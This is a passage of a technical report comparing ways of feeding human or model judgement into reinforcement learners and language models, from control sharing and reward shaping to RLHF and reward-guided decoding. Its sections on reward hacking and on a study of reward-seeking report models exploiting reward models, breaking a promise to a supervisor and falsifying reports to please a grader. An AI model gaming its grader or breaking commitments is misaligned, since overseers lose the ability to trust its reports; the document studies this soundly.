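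A policy-gradient agent could use the same selection rule, but it would have to store a different behaviour distribution for each method and keep the shaped rewards out of a critic that the other methods share. The rule also measures reward while the feedback is active, so it could favour a method that improves the agent's behaviour only during feedback over one that teaches it to act alone. Scoring the methods in separate test episodes without feedback would avoid this but require more experience.

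### A direct test with a policy gradient

*Directed Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2018) compared advising a policy-gradient agent on its actions with giving it added reward. The agent had to cross five rooms on a grid of 29 by 27 cells, choosing among five multi-step moves, such as walking to a particular door. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other cell. The agent learned from full returns, and a program simulated the teacher.

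In the advice condition, the teacher named the right move before the agent chose, and the program multiplied the policy by a distribution with all its weight on that move. In the added-reward condition, the teacher judged the move afterwards and added −5 to the reward if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. The teacher gave feedback on 5% of decisions in each condition, or about 1,000 times in 1,000 episodes. Advice improved returns early on and remained ahead to the end. Added reward made no significant difference at first (p = 0.42) and helped slightly towards the end.

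Although Plisnier and colleagues call this policy shaping, advice with all its weight on one move always overrides the agent, just as in control sharing with β = 0.05. *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019) showed that the gradient through the combined policy is zero on such steps, because the advised move has a probability of 1 whatever the agent's own policy is. The update is therefore equivalent to one of the remedies described earlier, dropping the overridden steps from the gradient. The agent learns from its own choices on the other 95% of decisions, which lead to the goal more often because of the advice.

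Of the evidence here, this comes closest to testing the choice between control sharing and reward shaping for a policy-gradient agent, and it matches Knox and Stone's ranking. But the two teachers gave different information. Naming one of five equally likely moves conveys about 2.3 bits, while ruling one out conveys only 0.3. Approval also had a value of 0, so the agent could not tell it from silence. Part of the difference may therefore come from what the teacher said rather than where the program used it.

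According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Krening and Feigh compared action advice with critique and found that advice took less training time, led to better performance and gave users a better experience. A fair test of the three methods would give each one the same judgements, for example by training a single feedback model and using it in all of them.

In their second experiment, Plisnier and colleagues compared an agent given 700 pieces of advice with one given 10,000 punishments. The teacher responded to every decision until the advice or punishments ran out. The advised agent eventually caught up with the punished one and slightly overtook it, and Plisnier and colleagues concluded that advice needed an order of magnitude less human effort. Their later derivation undermines this conclusion, because it implies that if the program overrode every decision during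 the advice period, as described, the gradient was zero throughout and the advice could not have taught the policy anything. Whatever the agent learned must have come from the unassisted episodes that followed.

The 2018 paper also mentions in passing that PPO diverged in its tests when even a few outside instructions overrode the agent's actions. It gives no figures, but the result is consistent with the problem of storing π as the denominator when μ chose the action. A designer using control sharing with PPO therefore cannot rely on the SARSA results and should first test the corrected update with a simulated teacher.

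In a small example from the same paper, learners respond differently to a mistaken teacher. In the first state, the agent can take 1 point or move to a second state, where one action earns 10 points and the other loses 10. The teacher always forces the losing action. Q-learning still values the second state at 10 and keeps going there, while SARSA and the policy gradient learn to take the 1 point. Plisnier and colleagues present this as robustness to bad advice, which it is while the teacher remains. Once the teacher leaves, an agent that keeps taking the 1 point earns 9 points less per episode than it could, and it rarely visits the second state, where it could find this out.

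### Recent systems with PPO and other actor-critics

Newer work uses policy-gradient learners more often, usually with an AI model as the teacher, and papers still differ in where they apply the feedback. *Ask the Expert* (October 2026), a system for defending computer networks, uses reward shaping alone. PPO chooses every action, and the program adds a bonus of at most β when the choice matches a language model's suggestion or a related action. A wrong suggestion therefore cannot override the agent, and the trained agent does not need the language model. The suggestions also expire after a fixed number of batches. However, the cap applies to each bonus separately, so repeated bonuses can add up to more than the task reward.

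*MIRA* (2026) adds guidance to PPO's advantage and fades it out, so that the task reward determines the final policy. This resembles adding the trainer's signal to a task advantage, as described for COACH. *Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025) adds an imitation term to an actor-critic's loss, which raises the probability of the action that a vision-language model suggests. With discrete actions, the program switches the term off when the critic already rates the suggested action highest. With continuous actions, it switches the term off when the suggestion is within a set number of standard deviations of the agent's average action. The paper calls this policy shaping, although the term changes the update and doesn't directly change the probabilities from which the agent draws its actions.

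These systems show that PPO and other actor-critics can use guidance in several places, but their scores are not a basis for ranking the methods, because the systems also differ in task, teacher and learner. Studies with people in the loop do not settle the choice either. Dagenais and David used a policy-gradient agent, but compared how much advice to give rather than where to apply it. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* tested human takeovers on several tasks, but only with two value-based learners.

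## Steering language-model agents by reward or at the point of choice

The most widely used policy-gradient agents are language models. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token. A softmax gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Developers can train the model on a reward that reflects human judgement, or reweight its choices as it writes, without changing its parameters. With the penalty that developers usually add to the reward, both approaches have the same ideal result, but they differ in how much computation they need and in how they fail.

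### A reward fitted to comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three stages, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. They then ask people to compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to these comparisons using the comparison formula given earlier. The reward model r(x, y) scores answer y to prompt x. Finally, they train the fine-tuned model, often with PPO, to write answers that score highly.

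The last stage includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is normally the fine-tuned model. The objective is the average of r(x, y) minus

τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL is the same divergence as the quantity D in the section on logging. Papers usually write β for the penalty weight τ, but it has the opposite effect to the human weight β, because a larger τ makes the feedback count for less.

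GRPO, the group-relative method mentioned earlier, has no critic. It samples several answers to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight answers are right, the baseline is 0.25, so the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Many versions also divide by the standard deviation. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it was the decisive step or filler.

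Mishra and colleagues also warn of a bias when an agent acts over several turns, because GRPO credits each action with rewards from earlier turns. An action cannot affect those rewards, so they serve only as a poor baseline.

RLHF resembles reward shaping because it puts human judgement into the reward, but, like TAMER, it has no separate task reward. Potential-based shaping could therefore at most preserve the best policies for the reward model, including any that exploit its mistakes, so its guarantee doesn't protect the developers' goal.

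Developers also train models on rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. This restores a task reward, but the penalty for departing from the reference model can still change which policy is best, because it favours what that model already tended to do.

### Two routes to the same policy

Suppose the agent makes a single choice and the reward for action a is τ · log π_F(a), where π_F is the feedback policy from policy shaping. The penalised objective is

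Σ_a π(a) · τ log π_F(a) − τ Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

Combining the logarithms gives

−τ Σ_a π(a) · log( π(a) / (π_ref(a) · π_F(a)) )

Now let Z be the sum of π_ref(b) · π_F(b) over all actions b, and let π*(a) = π_ref(a) · π_F(a)/Z. The objective becomes

τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy multiplied by the feedback policy and normalised, which is what policy shaping computes. Training on the reward moves the agent toward this policy step by step.

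Korbak and colleagues (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that, for any reward r, the best policy is proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/τ). In this report's terms, this is action biasing with a human weight of 1/τ.

In the two-action example, policy shaping with one approval at C = 0.8 immediately raises the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.31. Training on the penalised reward, with the same starting policy used as the reference, τ = 1 and a step size of 1, raises it to 0.24 after 10 expected updates and 0.30 after 20. The probability never goes above 0.31, because beyond that point the added penalty outweighs the gain in reward. Always picking A would give an objective of −2.53, compared with −1.47 for the reference policy and −1.35 for the best policy.

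The equivalence requires the reference policy to stay fixed. If the designer makes the trained policy the new reference and trains again on the same approval, the probability of A rises to 0.64, as if the person had approved twice. The equivalence also requires a policy that can represent any set of probabilities. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it may be unable to match π* on all of them.

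In practice, training may also stop long before it reaches π*. With τ = 0.005, a value from one of the experiments below, a reward difference of 0.1 would multiply the odds between two answers by e²⁰, or about 485 million, at π*. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit penalty is often little different from stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. The formula describes where training would end, but if developers stop early, the model also depends on the path training took.

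### From one choice to a sequence

Many RLHF methods treat a whole answer as one choice, so the equivalence holds for complete answers. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof for an agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through. If chance affects the outcome, though, the reweighted distribution also makes lucky events more likely, which no policy can do. Plain text generation avoids this problem because adding a given token always has the same result.

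A program that steers a model token by token needs a feedback factor for each token. The exact factor is the average of exp(r/τ) over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to add ten more tokens, so the program has to approximate. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) derives the exact factor and proposes a rule that needs less computation, based on a reward model for unfinished text.

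*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses the expected reward of the finished answer, assuming the reference model writes the rest. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to begin with X or Y. After X, it earns a reward of 1 one time in ten and otherwise 0. After Y, it always earns 0.5. With τ = 0.25, the two rules give different results:

| Rule | Factor for X | Factor for Y | Chance of beginning with X |
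|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: average of exp(r/τ) | 6.36 | 7.39 | 0.46 |
| Approximate: exp(average r/τ) | 1.49 | 7.39 | 0.17 |

The exact rule begins with X more often because it accounts for the program also steering the next token, which raises the chance of the good ending from 0.10 to 0.86. Rules that score each token as if steering stopped there undervalue openings that need further steering.

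### When the policy exploits the reward model

A policy trained to maximise a reward model's scores may learn to write answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, using a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. The reward model's scores kept rising during PPO training, but a separate language model acting as judge preferred the answers less and less often.

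Fu and colleagues' remedy, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the raw score r with

sigmoid(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the reference model's answer to the same prompt and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The new reward is 0.5 if the two answers score equally, 0.95 if the new one scores 3 points higher, and 0.99995 if it scores 10 points higher. Under the comparison formula, it is the probability that the new answer would win. Fu and colleagues call this reward shaping, although it transforms the only reward instead of adding to a task reward.

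The comparison covers several methods after one pass through about 33,000 training examples. Win rates are measured against the model before PPO and adjusted for answer length. MT-Bench is a conversation benchmark scored by a language model.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model before PPO) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
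| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping probably failed because its limits move with the running mean, so the upper limit rises with the policy's scores. PAR and rescaling both keep the reward between 0 and 1.

The bounds mainly affect how the model learns and hardly restrict where training would end. With τ = 0.005, a reward between 0 and 1 could still multiply the odds by as much as e²⁰⁰. But once an answer scores well above the reference, a higher score adds almost nothing to the reward, and the critic never has to predict very large returns. Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with GRPO, which has no critic, and this supports their view that critic stability matters.

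The gap between 0.1% and 70.8% overstates how much PAR improves the best model a developer could get, because Fu and colleagues report only a limited gain at each run's best checkpoint. The main benefit is that the model stays good for longer, so the developer doesn't have to stop training at exactly the right time. Strengthening the penalty by raising τ from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. One of the four models they tested, Qwen3-4B, showed no clear collapse even with the raw score.

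### Learning to please the grader

A model may also learn to reason about whatever assigns its reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Such a model looks the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore made the two conflict:

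1. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards one behaviour and another party wants the opposite. The other party might be users or OpenAI's leadership.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks, without stating the preferences in the prompt, and measured how differently the copies behaved.

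The models came from four stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The first tests used harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later models sided with the grader more often, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports a clear rise on two of its four main evaluations and mixed results on the other two.

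Another test asked the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
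| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A task that tempted the model to falsify reports showed a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tasks. For gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

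To check the method, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party. The measurement identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four evaluations. The o3 results come from a single training run and from models without safety training, so they do not show how often released models behave this way. They also concern rewards in general, not specifically human approval.

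These results complicate the earlier advice to test an agent with all human influence turned off. The late model broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. If a model expects its test to reward honesty, a good result may not predict what it will do when it expects a different reward, or none.

### Steering agents in text games

Researchers used text adventure games for an early comparison between changing an agent's reward and steering each of its choices. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) labelled the morally significant actions in 25 games by going through more than 400,000 lines of source code. A language model proposed actions and a Q-learner chose among them. A separate classifier, trained on everyday moral judgements, flagged actions as immoral.

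To steer the agent's choice, the program subtracted 10 from the value of every flagged action, which is action biasing with disapproval only. If the agent samples from a softmax of its values, this subtraction divides the odds of a flagged action by about 22,000. For reward shaping, the program instead subtracted 0.5 from the reward after an immoral action. Hendrycks and colleagues tested both methods with the classifier and with the true labels. Each harm score below is the total severity of the agent's harmful actions in an episode.

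| Method | Harm, using the classifier | Harm, using the true labels | Game completed, using the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.13 | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping | 2.15 | 1.26 | 3.68% |
| Steering the choice | 1.90 | 0.13 | 3.64% |

Steering the choice worked better in both cases, and its advantage was much larger with the true labels. The classifier was right on only 63.4% of a hard set of test questions, and its mistakes limited both methods. With the classifier, steering reduced harm by 39%, although the paper's text gives 64%. The comparison used only one penalty size for each method. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that reward shaping has the advantage that it can evaluate an action after its consequences are known.

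Steering barely lowered the agents' scores in these games, but the agents completed less than 4% of each game on average and may rarely have had to choose between making progress and avoiding harm. In expert playthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral, so an agent that avoided them all would eventually miss out on points.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) makes that trade-off easier to measure. It has 134 text games labelled for ethical violations, power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being. Its "artificial conscience" agent subtracts a penalty from the values of harmful actions during training.

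Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, instead steered agents that had already finished training. They trained a classifier for each kind of harm and turned its scores for the available actions into a probability distribution favouring the less harmful ones. The agent then drew its action from

(1 − α) · agent's distribution + α · classifier's distribution

Mujtaba and colleagues call this policy shaping, but it is closer to control sharing, like the averaging described earlier. Here α is the probability of handing over the choice. The agent was again a Q-learner with a softmax over its values. The next table shows results on ten games, with points given as a percentage of those available and the other scores scaled so that an agent acting at random scores 100.

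| Agent | Points | Ethical violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points alone | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Artificial conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Compared with the agent trained on points alone, steering with α = 0.5 reduced violations by 38% but lost 47% of the points. The artificial conscience, a penalty applied during training, reduced violations by 35% and lost only 7% of the points, a much better trade-off for overall harm. At α = 1, the trained agent has no influence on the choice, and the score is no better than random play.

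Steering after training reduced a single named behaviour more than the artificial conscience did. With α = 1, the killing score was 50 for the agent steered away from killing and 102 for the artificial conscience. For deception, the scores were 65 and 98. But reducing one harm sometimes increased another, because a scene might offer deception as the alternative to violence.

Averaging probably explains part of the loss of points. When none of the actions is harmful, the classifier's distribution still gets half the weight at α = 0.5, even though its ranking of harmless actions has nothing to do with the game. A threshold avoids this by changing the agent's choices only when the classifier flags an action. In Hendrycks and colleagues' games, replacing the threshold with the classifier's raw probabilities reduced completion from 3.64% to 3.08%.

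Averaging also limits how far the program can suppress a harmful action. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and gives the harmful one a probability of 0.9, while the classifier's distribution gives it 0.01. An equal average leaves the harmful action with a probability of 0.46, but multiplying the two distributions and normalising reduces it to 0.08.

### Guiding a language model as it writes

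Reward-guided decoding steers a language model in the same way, one token at a time. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general rule, in which the program multiplies the model's probability for each possible next token by

exp(w · r)

where r scores the text so far with that token added. This is action biasing with w as the human weight. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) multiplies the model's probabilities by those of a second model raised to a power, which is policy shaping with an adjustable weight. Developers can then train a guide with, say, 7 billion parameters and use it to steer a model with 70 billion that would be too expensive to retrain.

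The program can also score complete answers. In best-of-n sampling, it generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. A softer version picks one of the n at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(w · r). As n grows, the result approaches the best policy for the penalised objective with τ = 1/w. Both versions can select a good answer only if the model produces one by itself. If it does so one time in ten, four samples contain at least one good answer 34% of the time, and ten samples 65% of the time. If it does so one time in a thousand, the program needs 693 samples for a 50% chance of getting at least one.

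Steering adds computation to every answer. Scoring the ten most likely tokens at each step of a 500-token answer takes 5,000 evaluations. Best-of-16 needs only 16 evaluations but generates 16 complete answers. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) falls between the two, generating text a block at a time and discarding candidates with low scores. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) draws candidate text from a smaller model and reports that this reduces delay by up to 28%. Training on a reward takes a lot of computation once, but the finished model then needs no more computation to run than before.

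Steering also depends on its classifier or reward model at every choice. It is still vulnerable to reward hacking because it is equivalent to optimising the penalised objective. If the reward model overrates an answer, exp(w · r) raises that answer's probability, just as training eventually would. A small n offers some protection because it gives the program few chances to find such an answer. The designer can also lower w immediately, whereas a trained model needs further training or an earlier checkpoint.

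Steering at the point of choice leaves the model's parameters unchanged. This is useful when different users need different rules, and it means the feedback cannot teach the model to please a grader. But anyone who can run the model without the steering gets the original behaviour, and someone who controls the steering can reverse it. When Mujtaba and colleagues used their classifiers to encourage harm in the artificial-conscience agent, deception, killing and intended harm rose almost to the levels of the agent trained on points alone.

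Developers can make the change permanent by training the model on its steered answers. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) links the penalised objective to supervised fine-tuning that weights each answer according to its reward. If the developer samples from the reference model and weights each answer by exp(r/τ), the fine-tuning target is the π* derived above. The fine-tuned model runs without the classifier, but it also learns the classifier's errors during training.
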